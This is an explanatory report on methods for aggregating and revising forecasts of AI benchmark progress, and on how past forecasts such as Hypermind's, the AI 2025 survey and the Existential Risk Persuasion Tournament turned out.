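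Metaculus' defaults suit most benchmark questions. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, a report on a Metaculus tournament, the platform takes the median forecast for yes/no questions and averages the distributions for numerical ones. The median keeps one careless reply from skewing a yes/no forecast, and averaging the distributions preserves the disagreement among forecasters. When a question has several answer ranges, the medians may not add up to 100%, so Metaculus rescales them. The platform's public forecast, which also gives recent forecasts more weight, has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016.

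### What a bare median hides

When an organiser averages distributions, the variance of the result (the square of its standard deviation) splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of their central estimates

The first part is each forecaster's own uncertainty, and the second is the disagreement between forecasters. In the example the two parts are 67 and 214, so disagreement accounts for 76% of the total.

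*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports this split for a real panel of 339 experts. On the questions that let people express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. Among members of the public, only 37% came from each person's own uncertainty. With the experts' split, the typical expert's interval is only about 70% as wide as the whole panel's (the square root of 0.49 is 0.7), so someone who asks a single expert will tend to underestimate how uncertain the answer is.

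The panel forecast how much of the sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. The median answer was 25%, but a quarter of the experts said 10% or less, and another quarter said 50% or more. Using the middle expert's 25th and 75th percentiles gives a range from 10% to 43%. Averaging the experts' distributions gives a range from 8% to 54%, which is over a third wider.

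The median expert expected the record score on FrontierMath to reach 75% by the end of 2030, but 23% of the experts gave median forecasts of at least 90%, which the report counts as saturation. That share matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on the benchmark in 2030, because a saturated benchmark is no longer useful.

In extreme cases, the combined forecast is close to almost nobody's own estimate. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities researchers gave for machines being able to do every occupation by 2080 or 2100, he found one large group near 0% and another near 100%. A reader who saw only an average would think the field was undecided.

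If most of the variance comes from disagreement between forecasters, the organiser should first check that everyone read the question the same way, and then ask the people at the extremes for their reasons. If most of it comes from uncertainty within each person's forecast, further discussion will probably help less than waiting for new scores. A report on a forecast should give the median, the interval from the averaged distributions and the range that covers the middle half of the forecasters' medians. With only eight forecasters, the report has room for all eight forecasts.

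### Weighting by track record

An organiser who trusts some forecasters more than others can use a weighted average. In the example, if the organiser doubles E's weight because of E's record, the group's mean probability of a score of 50% or more rises from 44% to 53%.

The best recent evidence for using track records comes from Metaculus' FutureEval tournaments, which compare AI forecasting systems, or bots, with professional forecasters. In spring 2026, Metaculus ranked 173 bots on one set of questions, then combined the forecasts of the best ones on a separate set. Using separate sets matters because there is no reason to expect a bot's luck on the first set to carry over to the second.

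The score in these comparisons is 100 × ln(b/h) on a yes/no question, where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. The top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Results got worse as the teams grew beyond ten. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the same pattern in the next tournament, where the top ten bots scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. If the professionals gave 70% to the outcome, a score of −12.08 would mean the bots gave it about 62%.

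These results support dropping weak forecasters but not fine-tuning the weights of good ones. After 297 questions, the spring's ten best bots had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, each with a confidence interval about 8.5 points wide, so Metaculus couldn't tell them apart. With 12 questions, which is more than most benchmark surveys have, the intervals would be about five times as wide. Two bots had averages high enough for the top five after answering relatively few questions, possibly by luck. Equal weights are the sensible choice for a benchmark panel unless the organiser has records covering hundreds of questions.

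### Extremising

Extremising means moving a combined probability further from 50%. The usual method multiplies its log-odds by a number a greater than 1:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p))

With a = 1.5, a forecast of 90% becomes 96%.

The argument for moving the average further from 50% is that each forecaster may hold only part of the evidence. If two people start at 50% and each learns a different, independent fact that moves them to 70%, their average is 70%. Someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and arrive at 84%. If both people had learned the same fact, 70% would be right.

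Tetlock and Mellers' team extremised its combined forecasts in the IARPA tournament, moving the probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, but those questions were mostly geopolitical. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports disagreement about the method among the 37 bot makers who gave advice to others, though few of the 37 could test their advice properly.

The case for extremising is weak on benchmark questions because most forecasters look at the same leaderboard and the same few announcements, and they tend to be wrong together. Before OpenAI announced o3, most people in AI Digest's survey expected low FrontierMath scores, and extremising would have made the group more confident of them. An organiser should leave the extremising parameter a at 1 unless the same panel's combined forecasts have proved too cautious over a long series of resolved questions.

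### AI systems as forecasters

In the summer 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters beat the top ten bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. On a yes/no question, that is roughly the difference between giving the outcome a probability of 70.2% and 70%. Two equally good teams would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

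The result doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. In spring, when the gap was similarly small, the 95% confidence interval ran from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. Wilson also found that four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot in summer. Nine had done so in spring.

A second comparison comes from ForecastBench, which tests AI systems against superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. For the leading system, from Cassi AI, the one-sided p-value was 0.41. That system was also the first identified system to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute acknowledges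 that it last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them statistically, which becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' forecasts to clients, objected in July. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) argues that the comparison uses people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to how superforecasters work. It also says that many of the questions, even some classed as market questions, can be answered from databases.

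The objection about working alone is fair, but it applies much less to Metaculus' tournaments. In spring, the professionals had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments, but the bots still came close. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus' professionals as leading "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but not in either of the 2026 tournaments.

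Good Judgment's objection about copying matters more for anyone who wants to add AI to a group. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on some questions, and in an earlier analysis GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system can match superforecasters and still add no information beyond the market price. If three AI members of a ten-member panel all repeat Manifold's price, that price gets 30% of the weight even though nobody chose to give it that much. The organiser should therefore keep market prices out of the AI's instructions and search results, or count the market as one member and leave out any AI that copies it.

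These results don't show how well AI forecasts AI progress. The spring tournament's 17 categories included artificial intelligence, but Metaculus compared the two teams by type of question, not by topic. Two of its example questions about AI companies were whether OpenAI would file to go public and whether the US government would still label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. ForecastBench's automatically generated questions come from data on armed conflicts, economies and share prices, and from Wikipedia. Most questions in these tests also resolve within months, while many benchmark forecasts run for a year or more.

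AI is still useful to a benchmark panel for research. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that such systems couldn't compete with the best people. He also says AI systems can't always read web pages that rely on JavaScript. A system that can't open a benchmark's leaderboard may start from an old record, so the organiser should put the current record in the question.

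An AI system should normally count as one member, however many times the organiser runs it. If n forecasts each have an error variance of σ² and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors of repeated runs of the same model have a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible, averaging ten forecasts reduces the error variance by only 18% compared with a single run. Counting the ten runs as ten members would give the model more weight than eight people while adding little information.

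### How forecasts moved when new models appeared

Epoch AI reported that the median FrontierMath forecast in AI Digest's survey was about 30% below the eventual answer of 40.7% before o3's announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. But Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's score of 24% was above the earlier median, so that median was more than 40% below the answer. Epoch AI probably meant percentage points, which would make the medians about 11% and 51%.

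The survey's overall median of 40% was almost exactly right, partly because it combined old forecasts that were much too low with new ones that were too high. An organiser can't count on errors cancelling out like this, so after a major announcement it is better to ask everyone for a new forecast and combine only the forecasts made since.

On Metaculus, the median for the same question fell from 65.7% in February 2025 to 42.4% later, less than two points above the answer. This drop doesn't necessarily show that forecasters revised well, because their number also grew from 15 to 22. If all seven newcomers had given very low forecasts, the median would have moved from the eighth-lowest of the original 15 forecasts to between the fourth- and fifth-lowest, even if nobody had changed their mind. To measure revision, the organiser has to compare forecasts from the same people.

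Cotra published the reasoning behind her forecast of METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. In January she raised this to a median of 24 hours because recent growth might be faster, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. In February Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours. By early March she had abandoned her forecast as too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

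Her January forecast implied about a 1% chance of a horizon above 100 hours, if we extend the upper half of her distribution as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. She had moved only a little above the long-run trend, and her interval left little room for a much faster pace. METR may be unable to measure a 100-hour horizon with its current tasks, as she pointed out, so the new forecast could be right without anyone being able to confirm it. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring panel had even less time, since METR published a horizon close to their year-end median before their survey had closed.

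Cotra reviewed ten of her other forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). In January she had named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. By 13 August, AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks: finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel. She estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

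She used two AI models to help judge the results. One model's initial answer was that AI could already make a coherent four-minute film from a single paragraph. When she asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. She also refused to automatically raise her forecasts for extreme outcomes, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which are easier for AI.

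Sometimes a forecast moves because the test has changed. In spring 2026 a Manifold market gave about a 16% chance that the record on Tier 4 of FrontierMath would reach 80%. By mid-June another market gave a 99% chance. In between, Epoch AI had released the corrected test, and a model had already passed 80% on it. The old test probably had a ceiling of about 62%, so a low chance was reasonable for anyone who expected that version to decide the answer. The two markets may also have had different rules.

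Even without the new version, one jump from 16% to 99% wouldn't show that the first figure was wrong, since events with a 16% chance should happen about one time in six. It would be a bad sign, though, if a panel's forecasts moved in the same direction at every review, because a forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next month should raise it now.

### A procedure for revising

1. Before the first forecast, the organiser sets review dates, for example every three months. A new record that falls outside the group's 80% interval triggers an extra review within a week, and so does a revised test. A quarterly review alone could have missed the whole rise of the ARC-AGI-3 record in summer 2026.
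2. The organiser checks the reference figures and announces any corrections. AI Digest told its respondents that the record on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, was 35%. The organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45%.
3. Each forecaster privately enters a new forecast, or confirms the old one, before seeing anyone else's.
4. Each forecaster who makes a change records the reason.
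5. The organiser combines the new and confirmed forecasts and publishes the result next to the previous one. Anyone who hasn't replied drops out of the current figure, but their earlier forecast stays on file for scoring.
6. The group decides whether the question is still worth asking.

The fourth step takes a minute or two for each forecast. Cotra's revision would produce an entry like this:

| Field | Entry |
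|---|---|
| Date | Early March 2026 |
| Old forecast | 24 hours (15 to 40) |
| New forecast | More than 100 hours |
| New evidence | Claude Opus 4.6 measured at about 12 hours; it solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time |
| Assumption that failed | Growth only slightly faster than the long-run trend |
| Remaining problem | The tasks may be too short to measure the answer |

The organiser can label each reason for a revision as a new score, a change to the test or rules, a new argument, or the correction of a mistake. The labels help show at the end of the year how much of the movement came from changes in AI and how much from changes to the question. For the Tier 4 forecast, the reasons would have included both "new version of the test" and "stronger model".

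The sixth step keeps a panel from spending time on settled questions. A reasonable rule is to replace a yes/no question once the group's probability has been above 95% or below 5% at two reviews in a row, and a score question once its whole 80% interval lies within a few points of the ceiling. Measured by entropy, a question at 99% has about an eighth of the uncertainty of one at 16%. Requiring two reviews makes the panel less likely to drop a question because of a false report or a score that the tester later withdraws.

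A question can also become impossible to resolve. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would report higher risk scores for its models in each of four categories. By May 2025, two of the questions had resolved "yes", but the other two could no longer be resolved because OpenAI had stopped tracking one category and changed how it tracked the other. An organiser who discovers this during a review can void those questions and write new ones while there is still time to forecast them.

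The replacement question should cover the same subject but have an uncertain answer. For Tier 4, a higher threshold would soon have reached the maximum possible score, so a question about FrontierMath Erdős, where the first scores were close to zero, would be more useful. The organiser should keep the old question until its original closing date and score every forecast made on it. Otherwise the group's record would leave out the questions on which AI improved fastest.

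Scoring also has to account for when each forecast was made. Someone who enters 99% a week after the record has passed the threshold shouldn't get the same credit as someone who gave 60% six months earlier. The organiser can score each person's current forecast at every review date and average the results, so that a late correction counts only from the review where it first appears.

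## How forecasts for the coming year turned out

In 2021, forecasters predicted the highest scores AI would reach by June 2022, and their forecast for mathematics was far too low. Respondents to AI Digest's 2024 survey came closer on most benchmarks, but their forecast for one was off by 20 points, and they underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half.

### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the record score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025 on four benchmarks:

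- MATH, a set of contest problems for high-school students
- MMLU, multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, some at professional level
- Something Something v2, in which a model identifies actions in short video clips
- a robustness test based on CIFAR-10, in which a model classifies small images that someone has altered to fool it

Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four years. With 60 to 70 participants, that averaged about $20 per person for each forecast. The table shows how the 2021 forecasts turned out. The 2024 scores come from *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* (2024), an essay that compared the forecasts with public leaderboards.

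| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Forecast for June 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 32% | 87.9% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 68% | 90.0% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 83% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10 robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% | 81% | 73.7% |

The MATH record was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high. The record passed 50% on the last day that counted for 2022, when Google published its Minerva results. If Google had published a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the 2022 forecast would have been too high instead of too low.

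Minerva combined several improvements, which Steinhardt (2022) analysed in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. Google trained it on extra mathematical text, and it wrote out its reasoning before answering. It also produced many solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer, a step that alone added almost 17 points. MATH's creators had found that scores rose very slowly as models got bigger, so anyone who forecast from model size would have expected little progress.

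The 2022 results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. But both benchmarks test language models, so faster progress than expected in that field could have caused both misses.

Hypermind's software may have made the intervals too narrow, because it limited how widely people could spread their forecasts. Eli Lifland, who took part and later judged AI Digest's survey, thought there was a 40% chance that the limit explained the MMLU miss, but he was 90% sure that the MATH score would have been above his 95th percentile even without it. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, which used software without the limit. Its members gave about a one-in-four chance of a MATH score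 above 50.3% by 2026.

One reader of Steinhardt's review suggested that forecasters would do better to start from how quickly records had risen on other new benchmarks. Few people had tried MATH by 2021, so its low record was weak evidence of what a serious attempt could achieve. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, the record had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. A forecaster who had looked up a dozen such cases would probably have given a wider interval.

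Robustness was the only benchmark on which the 2022 forecast was too high, which worried Steinhardt because it suggested that AI's capabilities were improving faster than its safety. By 2024 the video forecast was too high as well. The essay suggests that researchers may have moved from images and video to language models after 2021. If so, the crowd erred in both directions because it hadn't foreseen that shift.

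### Forecasting the same tests a year later

In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. He and his research group spent an hour listing considerations, looking up facts, making estimates, discussing them and revising them.

For MATH, he started from the record's rise of 2.9 points a month since March 2021, which would take it to 85% by June 2023. He expected progress to slow to 60% of that pace, because other benchmarks had slowed after a large first jump, and this gave him 71%. He then added up improvements that researchers could easily make, such as a better way of choosing among Minerva's many solutions, and got 71% again.

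He also allowed for a year without progress. Leading language models had appeared about 1.7 times a year. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in a year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. Work aimed at mathematics might still raise the record, so he put the chance of no significant progress on MATH at 12%. Finally, he raised his median to 73%, closer to the Metaculus forecast.

For MMLU, he noticed that two existing models had different strengths. Chinchilla held the overall record of 67.5%, but Minerva did much better on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, with 75.0% against 54.9%. A model that matched the better of the two in every field would gain

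(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and score 74.2%. Hypermind's median was 72.5%, so its forecasters expected less in a year than the two models could already have achieved together.

Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* and a matching question about MATH used Hypermind's rules, so the platforms' forecasts can be compared directly. These were the medians in July 2022:

| Forecaster | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
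|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | Close to Steinhardt's |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had, and that Hypermind had done worst. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, where their narrow range contained the result, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. They had less excuse than the others, because their forecasts closed a month later, after Steinhardt had published his reasoning. One contestant thought that Hypermind's traders knew less about AI, and that seeing the current scores on the site had kept their forecasts low.

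The final Metaculus forecast for MMLU was even closer, with a median of 86.6% and the middle half of the probability between 85.6% and 87.9% (Metaculus, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*). But GPT-4 had already set the record of 86.4% in March 2023, so forecasters only had to judge whether anyone would beat it before the end of June.

Steinhardt also checked his reasoning. He had named most of the sources of progress on MATH and guessed their sizes fairly well, but had forgotten that developers would train bigger models on more data. He had thought the most promising improvement was a better way of choosing among solutions. This added about ten points in the paper that set the record, but the gain didn't count towards the answer because the researchers had trained the method on data that the rules excluded.

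The forecasts for later years depended heavily on when people made them. In July 2022, just after Minerva's release, Metaculus forecasters predicted scores of 83% on MATH and 88% on MMLU in 2024, which were too low by 5 and 2 points. Hypermind's 2021 forecasts for the same date were too low by 56 and 22 points.

The 2024 MATH score may not count. A member of the team that built the benchmark says that results obtained with calculators or scripts are excluded, and the essay's entry for the record, GPT-4 Turbo "w/structure", leaves unclear whether the model used any. The 2025 forecast was too low in either case. Hypermind's crowd forecast 52% for mid-2025, but Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question about the record at the start of that year, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved at 94.8%. Metaculus' copy of Hypermind's question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance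 on the MATH dataset* (2022), closed on 29 June 2025, but Metaculus postponed its scheduled resolution by two months.

### The AI 2025 survey

AI Digest's survey had 421 respondents after the organisers filtered the data. AI Digest recruited through X, its newsletter and its own contacts, and well-known forecasters shared their answers with their followers. *Predict 2025 AI capabilities by Sunday*, a forum post by Jonas_, encouraged readers to bring in "AI public intellectuals or discourse influencers".

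The forecasters differed from the general public and even from typical AI researchers. Epoch AI found that 73% had professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. Nine in ten expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2040. Three-quarters put the chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at more than 10%.

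| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% of 132 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% of 111 |
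| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% of 111 |

Only a few dozen people explained their forecasts, so the reasons below may not be typical.

**Cybench.** The median forecast was 20 points too low, or about eight of the 40 tasks. Many respondents pointed to the difficulty of the tasks and didn't extrapolate the trend in scores. Others expected companies to withhold high scores to avoid scrutiny, since such scores would suggest that a model could carry out cyberattacks. The outdated starting figure also added to the error. The median forecaster expected a rise of 27 points, and the same rise from the true record of 45% would have given 72%, halving the error.

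**OSWorld.** Respondents disagreed about why AI was bad at using a computer. Those with high forecasts blamed engineering problems that developers would solve with time and effort. Those with low forecasts thought the tasks required a good understanding of images, which language models lacked. Epoch AI points out that a model can do much of OSWorld by typing commands, without looking at the screen, which few people probably knew at the time. The question also gave a human score of 72.4%, which some people may have treated as a limit, although the record ended the year just above it.

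The median forecast for **SWE-bench Verified** was 7 points too high. Respondents argued that reasoning models are well suited to programming, that companies train for this benchmark and that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI thinks all three arguments are broadly right and is puzzled that the record score didn't come closer to 90%.

The starting figure may partly explain why the SWE-bench forecast was too high. Binksmith and colleagues explain that o3's 71.7% didn't count under the survey's rules because it was the best of five attempts at each problem. The record for single attempts at the end of 2024 was 62%. Going from 71.7% to the forecast of 88% adds 1.06 to the log-odds, and the same gain from 62% leads to 82.5%, less than two points above the result. Measured from 62%, the record gained 0.95 in log-odds during 2025, about as much as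 the FrontierMath record, so progress on SWE-bench was not unusually slow.

On RE-Bench, people who forecast a score of 1.2 or more expected developers to train for such tasks, which give fast feedback. Those who forecast below 0.9 mostly gave no real argument, and one called the figure a naive guess. Those in between tended to extrapolate from past progress, but arrived at different scores.

On FrontierMath, the overall median was accurate, but the median among people who answered after o3 was about 51%, which was ten points off. Epoch AI's reviewer had thought even 75% reasonable, since only a quarter of the problems were at research level. If we count only the sound problems, o3's reported score rises from 24% to 42%, and the gain that the later respondents expected would have taken the record to 71%, which matches the actual record on that scale. They may have judged AI progress correctly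 and been wrong only about the test, although OpenAI's figure for o3 was higher than Epoch AI's own.

### Revenue and risk levels

The revenue forecast was the worst in the survey. The outdated starting figure explains only part of the shortfall, because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year.

The question also included OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion in sales for 2025, which most people seem to have discounted. OpenAI began the year at an annualised rate of about $5.5 billion, so to meet the projection with steady growth it would have had to end the year at a rate of about $17.7 billion. That is more than the median forecast for all three companies. Discounting the projection made the forecasts worse, although it is usually sensible to doubt a company's projection of its own sales.

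The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. All three questions resolved "yes" in Epoch AI's review, including the CBRN question, which AI Digest had expected to leave unresolved. The average Brier score of the three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

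The CBRN miss came partly from how respondents read the criteria. A "high" rating required that a model either help an expert develop a novel threat or give meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many argued that truly novel threats were beyond AI, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also underestimated how much AI could help people with basic training, which was enough for a "high" rating.

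Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. That fits the revenue question, which gave only a handful of press reports on each company. It fits the public attention question less well, because that question included Gallup's monthly results, which had barely moved. Many forecasters answering it probably just picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

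### How far the intervals can be trusted

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 80% intervals contained the result, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. Only 36% to 39% of the people who answered each question gave a valid interval, though, and they may have been more careful than the rest. The share for OSWorld may also have been calculated before Epoch AI corrected that benchmark's result.

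Five results are also very few. If the results are independent, a forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the answer 80% of the time has a 74% chance of getting at least four of five right. A forecaster whose intervals contain the answer only 60% of the time still has a 34% chance. Adding respondents doesn't solve this problem, and the five results aren't fully independent, since one strong new model can raise several scores at once.

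The survey also can't show whose view of AI's long-term future is right. People who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups scored about the same, averaging −0.014 and +0.059 on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2 (higher is better). Chance could easily produce a gap that size (p = 0.39).

This weakens an inference in the AI Futures Project's summary of the results. The inference is that, naively, the world would be on track for such machines in 2030, because that was the respondents' median year and they were about right on benchmarks. People with later dates were just as accurate on the benchmarks. Someone can expect high scores and still think the scores are weak evidence of when AI will replace human workers.

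Rankings of individuals need similar care. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st of 413, behind two colleagues in 10th and 16th place. But he answered before o3, and he came eighth among the 138 people who did so.

### Why 2025 went better than 2021

Forecasting did not clearly improve. Hypermind's forecasts for 2022 missed by an average of 13.5 points, while the survey's forecasts missed by an average of 10.1 points on its four benchmarks measured in percentages. Without MATH, however, Hypermind's average miss would have been 5.5 points, smaller than the survey's.

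Scores rose much further in 2025, though, so it is fairer to ask how much of each rise the forecasters foresaw:

| Benchmark and year | Actual rise | Forecast rise | Share foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2022 | 43 points | 6 points | 13% |
| MMLU, 2022 | 18 points | 7 points | 41% |
| Cybench, 2025 | 47 points | 27 points | 57% |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 48 points | 35.5 points | 74% |
| RE-Bench, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 94% |

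By this measure the survey's respondents did much better, because people now expected large rises. A steadier trend can't fully explain the improvement, since the OSWorld and Cybench records both rose by more in 2025 than the MATH record had by June 2022. Some respondents cited how quickly earlier benchmarks had saturated, and forecasters in 2021 had fewer such examples to learn from.

Timing mattered too. Minerva appeared after Hypermind's forecasts for 2022 had closed, whereas OpenAI announced o3 while AI Digest's survey was still open, and 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered after the announcement. The median forecast among those who answered the FrontierMath question before o3 was probably about 11%. They foresaw about a quarter of the rise from 2% to 40.7%, not much more than Hypermind's crowd did on MATH. Early and late respondents answered the same question in the same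 survey, so this is good evidence that the o3 announcement made the difference, though it isn't proof because people chose when to answer.

The evidence that the forecasters themselves were better is mixed. When Hypermind, Metaculus and Steinhardt forecast the same scores in 2022, Hypermind did clearly worse on MMLU, so the choice of forecasters does matter. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that AI experts had given the actual MATH and MMLU scores more probability than superforecasters had. But Lifland and Samotsvety, who were skilled forecasters, missed the jump on MATH. Forecasters who do well one year also don't reliably do well the next. At one point in 2025, Metaculus' median for FrontierMath was 64.7%, 24 points too high. Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI 2025 survey, but by early March 2026 her time horizon forecast for that year already looked clearly too conservative,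 as she wrote on Planned Obsolescence.

Better reference figures may also have helped. Hypermind and AI Digest both displayed current scores, so those alone can't explain the difference, but AI Digest added human scores, examples of tasks and, for some benchmarks, estimates of the maximum. The two worst underestimates in AI Digest's survey, on Cybench and revenue, both started from outdated figures. This is consistent with reference figures mattering, but two cases could easily be a coincidence.

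The two exercises can't separate these last two explanations, because the organisers, participants, benchmarks and information on the page all differed between them. An organiser could separate the explanations in a single survey by asking AI specialists and generalist forecasters the same questions in the same week. A random half of each group would see only the current record, and the other half would also see how quickly scores had risen on a dozen earlier benchmarks.

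## How longer-range forecasts turned out

Forecasters who looked more than a year ahead have mostly underestimated benchmark scores. In one case, AI passed the score most experts expected for the end of 2030 more than four years before that date. Many of the same forecasts were too high on other subjects, such as clean energy and the growth of computing power.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

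The 2022 tournament, with its several stages of solitary and team forecasting, included 172 questions. By September 2025, 38 of them had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chances that experts and superforecasters had assigned to four results in AI:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
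| QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad figures come from participants' forecasts of the year in which AI would win gold, so 2.3% is the chance superforecasters gave to a win that early.

The other three are harder to interpret, because a forecast of a score gives almost no probability to any exact value. The percentages are consistent with the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), the experts' median forecast for the 2024 record on MATH was 80%, with a 5% chance of a score above 95%. A bell curve fitted to those two points on the log-odds scale gives a 26% chance of at least 87.9%, the record in June 2024, which is close to the institute's 21.4%. On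 MMLU, Steinhardt's comparison with Metaculus implies that superforecasters saw a 5% chance of a score above about 90%. The record in June 2024 was 90.0%, and the institute's figure is 7.2%.

The institute's later panel, LEAP, uses fitted curves for a similar purpose. It asks each person for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) explains that the institute then finds the beta or gamma curve that comes closest to all three. The area under the curve above the result gives the chance of a result at least that high. When the result is extreme, this chance depends heavily on the shape of the curve, because the forecaster gave no percentiles below the 25th or above the 75th.

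If a group's forecasts are neither too high nor too low, percentages like those in the table should average about 50% over many questions. The superforecasters averaged 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. If the four results were independent, a well-calibrated group would average 9.7% or less about once in 1,000 tries, and 24.6% or less about once in 25. But better language models drove all four results, so they were not independent. If they had moved together completely, they would count as a single result, and the chances would be about one in ten for the superforecasters' average and one in four for the experts'. The actual chances lie between these two cases, so the superforecasters were probably too pessimistic about AI, while the experts may only have been unlucky.

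The superforecasters raised their MATH forecast a lot during the tournament. In the first stage, around July 2022, just after Minerva's result appeared, they gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024. Steinhardt thinks some of them may have run out of time, and that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva. By the final stage, around October, at least one participant was citing Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

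Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. However, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate on the MATH benchmark.

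The climate questions went the other way:

| Climate technology in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in a year | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

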